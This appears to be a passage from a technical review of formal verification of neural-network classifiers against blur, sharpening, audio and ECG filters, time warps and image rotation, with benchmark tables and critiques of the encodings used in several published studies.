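Brückner and Lomuscio tested box blur, sharpening and motion blur at four angles. Their MNIST benchmark had 45 queries on three fully connected networks, with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. They also trained ResNet18, a photograph classifier with 11.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and selected 50 images that it classified correctly. They used kernels 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide and let the strength range from zero to a maximum of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

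This makes 5,400 queries on the MNIST networks and 6,000 on ResNet18. The verifier, Venus, combined bound propagation with input splitting on $z$ and settled every query within the limit of 30 minutes per query. The published times must be totals for each group of queries, because many exceed 30 minutes. The average is about two seconds per query on the MNIST networks and between 75 and 300 seconds on ResNet18.

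The table gives the number of proofs, out of 45 for MNIST and 50 for ResNet18, when the strength could take any value from 0 to 1.

| Filter | MNIST, width 3 | MNIST, width 9 | ResNet18, width 3 | ResNet18, width 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 44 | 26 | 42 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 44 | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
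| Motion blur, 135° | 42 | 13 | 35 | 21 |

Every query missing from these counts ended in a counterexample, so the differences between the rows come from the networks and the filters, not from loose bounds. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the kernel's width and strength affected the number of proofs much more than network size did. The larger network mainly made the queries take longer.

As the upper limit on the strength of a nine-pixel box blur rose from 0.2 to 1, the number of proofs fell from 44 to 36, 24, 17 and 9 on MNIST, and from 46 to 43, 37, 22 and 10 on ResNet18. The strongest of these blurs average over about a third of the width of an MNIST digit, so people might also struggle to read some of the counterexamples.

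Sharpening was far less harmful than blurring. Brückner and Lomuscio suggest that this is because blurring destroys information while sharpening emphasises texture and edges. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

The MNIST networks also seemed sensitive to the direction of motion. At width 9 and full strength, Venus proved 36 queries for blur at 90 degrees, which smears the digit horizontally, and 26 for blur at 0 degrees, which smears it vertically. It proved only 16 and 13 for the two diagonal blurs. Brückner and Lomuscio conclude that the networks are especially vulnerable along the diagonals.

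Part of that gap comes from measuring width by the number of kernel entries. A nine-entry diagonal kernel spans nine rows and nine columns, so the centres of its end pixels are about 11.3 pixels apart, compared with 8 for a straight kernel. A fairer comparison uses the seven-entry diagonal kernels, which span about 8.5 pixels. At full strength these gave 30 proofs at 45 degrees and 22 at 135 degrees. The 45-degree blur then looks slightly less harmful than the vertical one, while horizontal blur remains clearly the mildest. Direction does affect the results for these networks, but diagonals stand out less than the table suggests. On ResNet18 the angles differed less, and with 50 images a difference of two or three proofs means little.

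### Speech, heart recordings and more photographs

Duong and colleagues ran their filter experiments on speech, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and images. The speech networks recognise spoken commands in clips about a second long (4,000 samples), and the ECG networks assign recordings of 2,714 samples to one of four rhythm classes. Both kinds are small convolutional networks that work directly on the waveform and have between 36,000 and 52,000 parameters. The three image classifiers come from verification competitions, and the largest has 2.5 million parameters.

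The speech and heart recordings were altered with low-pass filters, which weaken rapid fluctuations, high-pass filters, which weaken slow ones, and echoes. The images had motion blur at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Each filter was tested at maximum strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The verifier NeuralSAT ran on a machine with a GPU and had a limit of 30 seconds per query. It solved 3,342 of the 3,564 queries, proving 2,582 and finding counterexamples for 760.

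| Data | Greatest strength | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 0.5 | 349 | 1 | 10 |
| Speech | 1 | 296 | 45 | 19 |
| Photographs | 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs | 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| Photographs | 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |
| ECG | 0.1 | 248 | 5 | 35 |
| ECG | 0.5 | 153 | 79 | 56 |
| ECG | 1 | 77 | 174 | 37 |

The 94% of filter properties that the paper's conclusion describes as verified are those solved, including counterexamples. Proofs make up 72%. That figure depends on how many mild filters the benchmark contains. The same problems appear at all three strengths, and a proof up to strength 1 also covers the two smaller ranges. NeuralSAT proved 95% of the queries with strengths up to 0.1 and 48% of those with strengths up to 1, and the lower figure is the better guide to whether a network tolerates the whole filter.

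The ECG networks were much more fragile than the speech networks. Over the full range of strengths, NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 60% of the ECG queries and 13% of the speech queries. It also left more ECG queries than speech queries undecided. ECG queries timed out most often in the middle range, 56 out of 128, probably because a verifier finds failures more easily once they occupy a larger part of the range.

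Duong and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, arguing that filtering preserves the structure of speech but alters ECG signals more, as they are relatively unstructured. The experiment can't confirm this because the networks and the classification task change along with the signal. A difference in time scale may also contribute. A kernel a few samples wide covers about a millisecond of these speech clips. Heart recordings usually have far fewer samples per second, so the same kernel covers more of the heartbeat and can smooth away features that a classifier needs. Comparing filters whose frequencies are matched relative to each signal would help separate these explanations.

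Among the image filters, blur at 45 degrees again produced the most counterexamples, 185 in 540 queries. Blur at 0 and 90 degrees produced 133 and 138.

### Bounding each pixel by its neighbourhood

The method of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed bounds each pixel by the smallest and largest values in the kernel-width square around it, so it doesn't require choosing a filter. A standard verifier then searches the resulting box.

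The bounds are valid for any kernel whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Such a kernel replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which can't be lower than the smallest value there or higher than the largest. One proof for width 9 would therefore cover box blurs, motion blurs in every direction and Gaussian blurs up to that width, at every strength. It would also cover shifts of up to four pixels, because the kernel may put all its weight on one neighbour. Encoding a particular filter in a perturbation layer is less general, and each new kernel needs another query.

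Mziou-Sallami and Adjed describe the method as covering all possible values of the filter and mention image enhancement among its uses. That description is too broad, because sharpening filters have negative weights and can push a pixel outside the range of its neighbourhood. For example, sharpening can raise a white pixel among black neighbours from 1 to 2, when the neighbourhood's range is 0 to 1.

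Like other boxes, this one lets each output value vary independently. Consider the signal [0, 0, 1, 0] and averaging kernels three samples wide. The first output is always 0, and the bounds let each of the other three range from 0 to 1. If the kernel is $[a, b, c]$, the output is $[0, c, b, a]$, and the last three values must sum to 1. The box also contains [0, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 1], which no such kernel produces. Each bound is the tightest possible for its own sample because some kernel reaches it, but no single kernel reaches all the upper bounds.

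Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used DeepPoly, an analyser that computes linear bounds without splitting, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and verified at most 30% of the correctly classified images. Brückner and Lomuscio later reimplemented the neighbourhood bounds and ran them through Venus on their MNIST and ResNet18 benchmarks and two further CIFAR-10 benchmarks. They switched Venus to neuron splitting, which suits a region with as many dimensions as the image has pixels. Across 788 queries with widths from 3 to 9, Venus verified none, found 784 counterexamples and timed out four times.

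The two methods check different properties, so this comparison has limits. A network might be robust to every strength of horizontal blur and still fail when the image shifts by four pixels. The neighbourhood method should then report a violation, since its property includes that shift. Some of the 784 counterexamples may therefore correspond to real averaging kernels other than the blur of interest, while others may combine pixel values that no kernel could produce. The counts don't distinguish these cases, but they do show that the method was of no practical use on these networks.

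The version in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, which also failed to prove any of its queries, is looser in one important way because it ignores any requirement that the kernel's weights sum to 1. To allow for negative weights, Duong and colleagues applied interval arithmetic to the limits on the weights, which doesn't enforce that constraint.

A grey area where every value is 0.5 shows the loss. If a three-sample averaging filter varies from no effect to full strength, its central weight ranges from 1 to 1/3 and each outer weight from 0 to 1/3. Even with these separate limits for each weight, interval arithmetic only bounds the output between 0.17 and 0.83. The true output is exactly 0.5 at every strength, and using the minimum and maximum of the neighbourhood as bounds would also have given 0.5.

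A known filter allows a much tighter box. As the filter's strength increases, each sample moves in a straight line from its original value to its fully filtered one, so those two values are its exact bounds. If the full filter changes a pixel by 0.2, strengths up to 0.1 change it by at most 0.02, or about five steps on a scale of 255. Verifiers can sometimes prove robustness over boxes of that size, so the exact box might have yielded some proofs for mild filters. It would still include combinations of values that the filter cannot produce, so the single-parameter encoding would keep an advantage of unknown size.

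### Half a blur is not a shorter blur

Both teams start with the unfiltered input and move in a straight line towards the fully filtered one. At strength $z$ the network receives

$$(1 - z)\,x + z\,(P * x),$$

a mixture of the original and its filtered copy. Half strength of a nine-pixel blur is therefore a sharp image and a heavily blurred one superimposed in equal parts. A camera that moved only half as far would produce something else.

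The difference is easiest to see at a sharp vertical edge between black pixels (0) on the left and white pixels (1) on the right. The table shows horizontal blurs of this edge.

| Image | Third pixel to the left | Second to the left | First to the left | First to the right | Second to the right | Third to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine-pixel blur, full strength | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
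| Nine-pixel blur, half strength | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Five-pixel blur, full strength | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

The half-strength blur keeps a jump of 0.56 at the edge, with faint blurring on either side. The five-pixel blur turns the edge into a ramp with steps of 0.2. A network that relies on edges may therefore handle the half-strength blur but fail on the five-pixel one.

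The difference is even larger for fine patterns, such as vertical stripes that repeat every five pixels. A five-pixel horizontal blur erases these stripes because it averages one full period at every position. A nine-pixel blur at half strength leaves them with about 44% of their original contrast. The sharp half of the mixture contributes 50%, and the blurred half, in which the stripes are faintly inverted, subtracts about 6%. Proving that a classifier tolerates this mixture therefore doesn't show that it can do without the stripes.

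Each weight in a motion-blur kernel is the share of the exposure that the camera spends at a given offset. A half-strength mixture therefore describes a camera that stays still for half the exposure and sweeps across all nine pixels during the other half. A sudden knock to a tripod might produce this blur, but steady movement with a shorter exposure would not.

The mixture is exactly right for some filters. If an echo kernel keeps the original sound at full volume and adds a delayed copy, lowering $z$ makes the copy quieter. In sharpening, $z$ scales the amount of local contrast added to the image. In both cases, $z$ corresponds to a control that an engineer would recognise. The mixture also works for a three-pixel horizontal or vertical blur. At half strength, the blur's weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, the same as those of a blur 1.5 pixels long in which each pixel is weighted by how much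 of it the blur covers.

Varying a filter's strength is different from varying its blur length or cutoff frequency. If a low-pass filter removes a high tone entirely, applying it at half strength leaves the tone at half its amplitude. Raising the filter's cutoff would instead let more of the lower tones through while still blocking the highest ones. A proof over $z$ from 0 to 1 therefore covers the complete filter and its mixtures with the original input, but not filters with other cutoffs.

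For the same reason, the low-strength results are less reassuring than "up to a fifth of the blur" might suggest. Venus proved 44 of 45 MNIST queries for a nine-pixel box blur at strengths up to 0.2, but every image in that range kept at least 80% of the sharp original. The nine proofs over the whole range do cover at least one genuine nine-pixel blur, the one at full strength.

Enumeration can check actual blur widths, but only whole-number ones. Pei and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on ten images each, using every averaging kernel from 2 to 10 pixels wide. Depending on the network, the classifier failed at an average of 1.7 to 6 of the nine widths per image. In one example plotted for MobileNet, the prediction tended to fail at widths above 6.

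The parameterised kernel can close that gap for horizontal and vertical motion, because $B$ does not have to be the identity. If $B$ is the three-pixel blur and $A + B$ is the five-pixel blur, every kernel on the straight line between them is a true blur of some length between three and five pixels, with partly covered pixels at the ends. For example, a four-pixel blur has weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which is 37.5% of the three-pixel kernel plus 62.5% of the five-pixel one. Four such queries would cover every length up to nine pixels: from no blur to three pixels, three to five, five to seven, and seven to nine. Each would still have a single parameter and need only one linear layer.

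## Time warps and shifts of signals

Mixing a recording with a delayed copy of itself produces an echo rather than a shorter delay. A single pulse becomes two weaker ones, and the mixture can remove a tone from a sound. At 4,000 samples per second, a 200 Hz tone repeats every 20 samples. A copy delayed by 10 samples has its peaks where the original has its troughs, so equal parts of the two cancel. Delaying the recording itself by 5 samples leaves the tone as loud as before.

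The filter layer mixes the input with a filtered copy, so it can't represent a gradual timing change of more than one sample. Representing such a change requires a layer that shifts where in the signal each sample's value comes from.

### Values between samples

A recording has values only at whole-number positions, so moving a sample by a fraction requires a rule for the gaps. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring samples. At position 2.3, it takes 70% of sample 2 and 30% of sample 3. In general, sample $j$ contributes to position $p$ with the weight

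$$\psi(p - j), \quad \text{where } \psi(k) = \max(0,\, 1 - |k|).$$

The weight is 1 when $p = j$ and falls to 0 one sample away, so at most two samples contribute to any position.

With linear interpolation, delaying a signal by up to one sample is the same as mixing it with a copy delayed by one sample. Mixing the copies delayed by one and two samples covers every delay between one and two, and so on, so ten queries, each with one linear layer, cover all delays up to ten samples. If only whole-sample delays matter, running the network on each delayed recording is enough.

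Linear interpolation also smooths the signal. Interpolating [1, −1, 1, −1] halfway between samples gives zeros, because each new value averages a 1 and a −1. Audio software usually resamples with formulas that use more samples and preserve more of the high frequencies. A counterexample at a fractional shift may therefore result partly from lost detail and not only from the change in timing.

### A separate offset for every sample

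VeriS describes a time warp with a list of offsets $c$, one per sample, which the strength $z$ scales. Output $i$ takes its value from position $i + z\,c[i]$:

$$x'_i(z) = \sum_j \psi\big(i + z\,c[i] - j\big)\,x_j.$$

Equal offsets shift the whole recording. Offsets that grow in proportion to $i$ change its speed. For example, with $c[i] = 0.05\,i$, the recording plays 5% faster at $z = 1$. Offsets that follow a sine wave alternately speed it up and slow it down. Because $z$ scales the offsets instead of mixing two signals, $z = 0.5$ moves every sample half as far as $z = 1$.

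The formula allows warps that reverse part of a signal. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives an example that applies the offsets [0, 2, 0, −2] to the signal [1, 2, 3, 4] and obtains [1, 4, 3, 2], so the last three samples run backwards. The warp preserves time order only while the positions $i + z\,c[i]$ increase with $i$. In this example, the last three positions all equal 3 when $z = 0.5$, and their order reverses at greater strengths. Realistic offsets have to change slowly enough from one sample to the next to avoid this.

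The paper's main illustration uses the same signal with offsets [0.2, −1.3, 0.4, −1.2]. At full strength the outputs come from positions 1.2, 0.7, 3.4 and 2.8, and the general formula gives these same numbers as output values, which matches the warped signal printed in the paper. The paper also derives a simplified matrix for this case, in which the second output is $1 + |1 - 1.3z|$, or 1.3 at full strength instead of 0.7. That expression is correct only up to $z = 1/1.3 \approx 0.77$, where the position passes sample 1. Sample 2 should have no weight beyond that point, but the absolute value gives it weight again. The fourth output has the same error above $z \approx 0.83$. VeriS's algorithm uses the general formula and the experiments stop at $z = 0.3$, so the error seems confined to the illustration.

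Position 0.7 lies before the first sample, and the formula treats the missing sample there as zero. The weights in that row therefore add up to only 0.7, although the definition of a position-varying perturbation requires 1. This does no harm if a recording begins in silence, but a heart recording that begins well away from zero would fade at the edge, which is a change in amplitude rather than timing.

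### Making the layer usable

The perturbation layer multiplies $z$ by each offset, adds the position $i$, subtracts every possible $j$, applies $\psi$, and sums the samples with the resulting weights. Duong and colleagues first encoded these operations directly, including the absolute value inside $\psi$. Verifiers accepted the encoded networks but solved none of the 1,944 warp queries.

The team then made two changes. They merged the multiplication by $c$ and the addition of $i$ into one linear layer, and turned the final weighted sum into another. With fewer layers, the verifier has less to do. They also replaced the absolute value using

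$$|k| = \text{ReLU}(k) + \text{ReLU}(-k),$$

which gives

$$\psi(k) = \text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(k) - \text{ReLU}(-k)\big).$$

For $k = -0.3$, the inner ReLUs give 0 and 0.3, and the outer one gives 0.7, which is correct. Neither change alters the function the network computes, yet with both changes NeuralSAT solved 947 of the 1,944 queries.

Duong and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to tighter bounds, because they consider the usual enclosure of an absolute value less precise than two ReLU enclosures. But straight lines can enclose $|k|$ just as tightly. If $k$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the upper line joins $(l, -l)$ to $(u, u)$, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1. Adding the standard bounds for $\text{ReLU}(k)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-k)$ gives exactly those lines. The rewriting probably helped because the tools handle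 absolute values poorly, and better support for them might work equally well. The experiment tested both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the merging contributed.

### Why one parameter needs 48 million neurons

The layer computes a weight for every pair of an output position and an input position, using three ReLUs per pair. A speech clip of 4,000 samples has 16 million pairs, so it needs 48 million neurons. A heart recording of 2,714 samples needs about 22 million. The same speech networks have only 41,000 neurons when a filter layer precedes them instead.

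Very little of this is information about the warp. The layer adds about 8,000 parameters to a speech network, roughly one offset and one sample value per position. Each output uses at most two samples, so at any given strength at most 8,000 of the 16 million weights are nonzero.

A more compact layer is possible because the warped signal is piecewise linear in the strength $z$, and its slope can change only where some $z\,c[i]$ is a whole number. Linear interpolation joins neighboring samples with straight segments. As $z$ rises, the position $i + z\,c[i]$ moves along these segments at constant speed, so output $i$ changes at a constant rate until the position reaches a sample, which happens when $z\,c[i]$ is a whole number.

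Take the signal [1, 4, 2, 3] with $c[4] = -2$. The fourth output comes from position $4 - 2z$. It starts at 3, falls to 2 at $z = 0.5$, where the position reaches sample 3, then rises to 4 at $z = 1$, where it reaches sample 2. One ReLU describes the whole path:

$$x'_4(z) = 3 - 2z + 6\,\text{ReLU}(z - 0.5).$$

If $z$ starts at 0 and no sample moves by more than one position, there are no bends inside the range. Each output is then

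$$x'_i(z) = x_i + z\,|c[i]|\,(x_{\text{next}} - x_i),$$

where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the neighbour in the direction of the offset. This has the form $x + zv$, so a single linear layer encodes it exactly and adds no ReLUs. VeriS would use 48 million for the same set of signals. With exact bounds on their inputs, all of those ReLUs would be stable and cost no precision, but the verifier would still have to process them.

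A warp of less than one sample is tiny for speech, since a sample lasts a quarter of a millisecond at this rate, but it could be substantial for data with hourly or daily readings. Under longer warps, the outputs are piecewise linear in $z$, and the number of bends depends on the offsets. In a uniform shift, all the outputs bend at the same values of $z$, so a shift of up to ten samples has ten straight pieces. Playing a 4,000-sample clip up to 5% faster moves the last positions by up to 200 samples and gives the outputs about 400,000 bends in total, so splitting the query at every bend could produce an enormous number of pieces. Giving each bend its own ReLU would still take less than 1% of VeriS's 48 million neurons, and each of those ReLUs becomes stable once the verifier has split the range of $z$ at its bend. The straight pieces also suit methods that analyse a network exactly along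 a line. Duong and colleagues did not test an encoding of this kind, so it is unknown how many more queries it would solve.

All of this assumes that the network receives the warped signal directly. Many time-series systems first subtract the mean of each window and divide by its standard deviation. A warp changes both numbers, and the square root and the division turn the straight pieces into curves. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, which studies a classifier that helps operators at CERN align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider. They placed the normalisation and a model of sensor noise in a layer before the classifier. Verifiers generally need special bounds for such operations, so the team used attacks to search for failures instead of attempting proofs. Their perturbations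 changed the signal's amplitude, not its timing, but warps would present the same obstacle.

### Which warps NeuralSAT could verify

The warp experiments used the same speech and ECG tasks as the filter experiments, with offsets that followed a linear, sinusoidal or Gaussian pattern. NeuralSAT had 60 seconds per query, twice the limit for filters. To keep the running times reasonable, Duong and colleagues tested only the first 10%, 20% or 30% of each warp, so no proof covers a warp at full strength. The table gives the number of proofs.

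| Data | Greatest strength | Linear | Sinusoidal | Gaussian | All shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.1 | 112 of 120 | 80 of 120 | 89 of 120 | 281 of 360 |
| Speech | 0.2 | 41 of 120 | 16 of 120 | 23 of 120 | 80 of 360 |
| Speech | 0.3 | 18 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 360 |
| ECG | 0.1 | 85 of 96 | 73 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 240 of 288 |
| ECG | 0.2 | 79 of 96 | 59 of 96 | 65 of 96 | 203 of 288 |
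| ECG | 0.3 | 66 of 96 | 23 of 96 | 35 of 96 | 124 of 288 |

All 947 solved queries ended in proofs. NeuralSAT found no counterexamples and left the other 997 queries undecided.

As the range widens, the share of speech queries proved drops from 78% to 22% and then to 5%, while the ECG share drops from 83% to 70% and then to 43%. Duong and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer speech recordings and the larger networks that result, which is plausible because the perturbation layer grows with the square of the length. They also suggest that linear warps do better because they change the signal less. Their preprint does not give the offsets in samples, so readers cannot convert a strength of 0.3 into milliseconds or tell whether a sinusoidal warp is harder than a linear one that moves the samples equally far.

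### What the timeouts leave open

Duong and colleagues take the absence of counterexamples as a sign that these warps preserve the structure of the signals. The 947 proofs support this interpretation for the ranges they cover. The other 997 queries are unsolved, which by the team's definition includes errors such as running out of memory, so some of these results may give little information about the classifier.

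Whether a query times out can depend heavily on the verifier. α,β-CROWN, set to divide the range of $z$, solved about 47% of the linear queries, 25% of the sinusoidal ones and 29% of the Gaussian ones. NeuralSAT proved 62%, 39% and 46%. The network was therefore robust in many of the queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided, and the same may be true of NeuralSAT's timeouts.

NeuralSAT's results on filters are also weak evidence against widespread failure. On the same two tasks, it found 304 counterexamples for filters, so it can find failures along a single parameter when they are common. But the warp networks are far larger, so it may have searched much less before time ran out. A direct test would take little computation, because the original classifiers are small and can be run on warped recordings without building the perturbation layer. If errors occupied 1% of the range of strengths, 300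 random strengths would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Testing that many for every timeout would take about 300,000 runs. Duong and colleagues do not report such a test.

Even so, sampling could only show that widespread failures were unlikely. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, measured how easily a search can miss rare failures. The classifier was a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, so timing can carry information. Each spoken command was encoded as pulse counts in 140 channels and 5-millisecond time bins. Dikmen moved one count at a time into a neighbouring bin and recorded the prediction for each of the 725,070 possible moves across 100 commands.

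The network classified 84 of the commands correctly before any change. For 13 of these, at least one move caused an error. For one command, only one of 6,941 moves did so. Trying 100 random moves per command would find, on average, 7.6 of the 13 vulnerable commands. Gradient-based searches, which ranked moves by their estimated effect on the network's scores, found seven or eight with the same total number of trials. Average accuracy did not reveal the vulnerability either, because some moves corrected existing errors and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00% for the original commands to 84.54% across the altered ones.

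Failures are easier to find when a warp has a single strength parameter than when a perturbation consists of thousands of separate moves, because nearby strengths produce nearly identical signals. However, the network can still fail within a narrow interval of strengths.

### Other guarantees about timing

If timing can change only in whole steps, checking every case proves robustness. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network* (2024) encodes spiking networks with timed inputs as constraints for a logic solver, and adds an algorithm to overcome the solver's limits. Dikmen describes this algorithm as a direct search through a finite set of time shifts, which can stop at the first failure. The number of cases grows rapidly when many pulses can move at once. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses optimisation to look for harmful retimings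 that keep the number and size of the pulses unchanged. It limits how far any pulse moves, the total delay, and how many pulses move. Because the method is an attack, it can find failures but can't prove that a network is robust.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for ordinary time series that does not fix the shape of the warp in advance. It measures changes by dynamic time warping (DTW), the distance between two series after they are aligned as closely as possible by matching samples at slightly different times. In one illustration, shifting a signal raises the ordinary distance from 0.2 to 1.4 but leaves the DTW distance at 0.2. The guarantees apply to anomaly detectors, which decide whether a stretch of data is unusual. In most of the experiments, the stretches are 50 samples long and samples can match others up to four steps away.

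Liu and colleagues give a statistical guarantee. They build a smoothed detector by running the original on 1,000 randomly disturbed copies of the input. With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed detector's decision stays the same for every signal within some ordinary distance $r$ of the input. To turn this into a DTW guarantee, they bound each sample by the highest and lowest values within four steps of it. This is the one-dimensional version of the neighbourhood box that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used for image filters. Let $R$ be the distance from the input to the farthest corner of that box. The guaranteed DTW distance is zero unless $r$ exceeds $R$, so the smoothing has to cover the whole box, including combinations of values that no warp produces.

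Between 11% and almost 100% of inputs received a non-zero guarantee, depending on the detector and the dataset. The highest share, 99.86%, came from a credit-card fraud detector whose F1-score, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.192 to 0.003 after smoothing. That share is misleading because a detector that almost never works can easily be stable.

The guaranteed distances also appear to be too large. With $M$ as the largest change that the box allows in a single sample, the theorem in *Fortifying Time Series* gives

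$$\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M.$$

By the paper's own argument, the guarantee should be $r - R$, the shortest distance from the box to any signal farther than $r$ from the input. Suppose there are two samples, the box lets each change by 1, and $r = 2$. The theorem gives 0.73, but moving both samples by slightly more than 1.41 produces a signal outside the protected region that is only about 0.59 from the box. The theorem's expression and $r - R$ are both positive exactly when $r$ exceeds $R$, so the correction does not change the percentages of inputs with a non-zero guarantee.

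Such a guarantee covers far more kinds of warp than a VeriS proof, along with small changes in amplitude. But it applies to the smoothed detector instead of the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong. Liu and colleagues leave classifiers to future work.

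## Rotating, scaling and moving images

A time warp moves samples along one axis, so with linear interpolation each output value follows a path of straight segments. When an image rotates, its pixels move along two axes at once and their values follow curves. Linear layers and ReLUs can only compute piecewise linear functions, so they cannot reproduce a rotation exactly. Most verifiers instead enclose the rotated images in a larger region, and they differ mainly in how tight that region is and how long it takes to compute.

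### One pixel under rotation

To rotate an image, software takes each output pixel, finds the location in the original that the rotation moves to that pixel, and reads the value there. The location usually falls between pixels, so the value has to be interpolated. Bilinear interpolation, the most common method, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Each pixel's weight is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance), where the distances are measured from the location in pixels.

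Take the output pixel 6 columns to the right of the centre and 8 rows above it. When the image turns clockwise by an angle $\theta$, this pixel reads from

$$(6\cos\theta - 8\sin\theta,\; 8\cos\theta + 6\sin\theta).$$

At 5 degrees that is (5.28, 8.49), so the location has moved $v = 0.72$ to the left and $w = 0.49$ upwards. While $v$ and $w$ both lie between 0 and 1, the output value is

$$(1-v)(1-w)\,p + v(1-w)\,p_{\text{left}} + (1-v)w\,p_{\text{up}} + vw\,p_{\text{diagonal}}.$$

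Multiplying this out gives $A + Bv + Cw + Dvw$, where $D = p - p_{\text{left}} - p_{\text{up}} + p_{\text{diagonal}}$. A ReLU layer can't compute the product $vw$ exactly.

Suppose the original pixel is white (1) and everything around it is black (0). The value is then $(1-v)(1-w)$, which falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.48 at 2.5 degrees and 0.14 at 5 degrees. A straight line from 0 to 5 degrees would pass through 0.57 at 2.5 degrees. The sines and cosines also bend the path, but nearly all the curvature here comes from the product. At about 6.9 degrees the location crosses into the next grid square, so the white pixel stops contributing and the value abruptly levels off at 0.

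A larger rotation spans many such pieces. As the image rotates through 30 degrees, a pixel 15 columns from the centre takes its value from ten different squares in turn, each with its own formula.

The product disappears when pixels move along only one axis. A horizontal shift, or a shear that slides each row sideways, acts as a time warp on every row, so ReLUs can encode it exactly. A diagonal shift by $s$ in both directions changes the white pixel's value to $(1-s)^2$, which is quadratic in $s$. Enlarging an image also moves pixels along both axes, and it divides their coordinates by the scale factor.

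### Rotation as a layer

Mohapatra and colleagues encoded rotation as a perturbation layer, as they had done for colour. The layer weights each pixel by 1 minus its straight-line distance from the point being sampled, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If that point is 30% of the way across a grid square in both directions, the farthest of the four surrounding pixels gets about 1% of the weight, compared with 9% under standard bilinear interpolation. Their proofs therefore cover slightly different images from those that bilinear interpolation produces.

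A bigger difficulty is that each original pixel affects a given output pixel only within a narrow range of angles, where its weight rises from 0 to as much as 1. Straight lines bound this spike loosely, even over 2 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would require splitting the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces.

Implicit splitting reduces the computation needed to verify a range of rotation angles in pieces. The verifier computes the range of values entering each neuron separately for each piece, then merges these into one range per neuron. From the merged ranges, it builds one set of straight-line bounds for all the pieces. The merged ranges are tighter than those from a single pass over all the angles, and the most demanding calculations happen only once.

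Implicit splitting checks all the pieces that share one set of bounds in a single pass, so it cannot handle a wide range of angles alone if averages of the rotated images look like another class. Mohapatra and colleagues got their best results by verifying each half-degree interval separately, with 100 implicit pieces in each. The table gives the average angle they could prove safe over 200 images, next to the average angle at which a grid search found a failure.

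| Network | One piece | 10 implicit pieces | Half-degree steps, 100 implicit pieces each | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.17° | 0.65° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| German road signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

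For digits and road signs, the largest perturbations proved safe are close to the smallest ones known to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, the gap for rotation averages 20 degrees or more. As in the colour experiments, each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong class.

### Fitting lines to samples

Bounding each sine, multiplication and maximum in turn loses some precision at each step. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that avoids this by treating the whole transformation as one function from its parameters to a pixel's value. For each pixel, DeepG returns a lower and an upper bound that are linear in those parameters.

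DeepG takes an image, a range of parameters, a number of samples and an error tolerance. It computes the lower bound for a pixel in three steps:

1. It samples parameter values and computes the pixel's value at each. Linear programming then finds the line that stays on or below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how far this line could rise above the true curve anywhere in the range, including between samples.
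3. It lowers the line by that amount.

The upper bound works the same way, with the directions reversed. If there are several parameters, the lines become planes.

In DeepG's example, an MNIST digit is rotated by between 0 and 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The fitted line, $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$, touches the values at the first and last samples. It isn't yet a valid lower bound, because at 45 degrees it gives 0.36 while the pixel's value is 0.30. DeepG computes a maximum violation of 0.08, adds a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers the line by the total to get the valid bound $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$.

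The second step is Lipschitz optimisation. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its slope never exceeds some number $L$. Such a function can rise by at most $Lh/2$ from the midpoint of an interval of width $h$ to either end, so evaluating it at the midpoint gives an upper bound for the whole interval. DeepG computes a guaranteed $L$ by applying interval arithmetic to the function's derivative. It then repeatedly splits the interval with the highest bound until no bound exceeds the largest value found by more than the tolerance.

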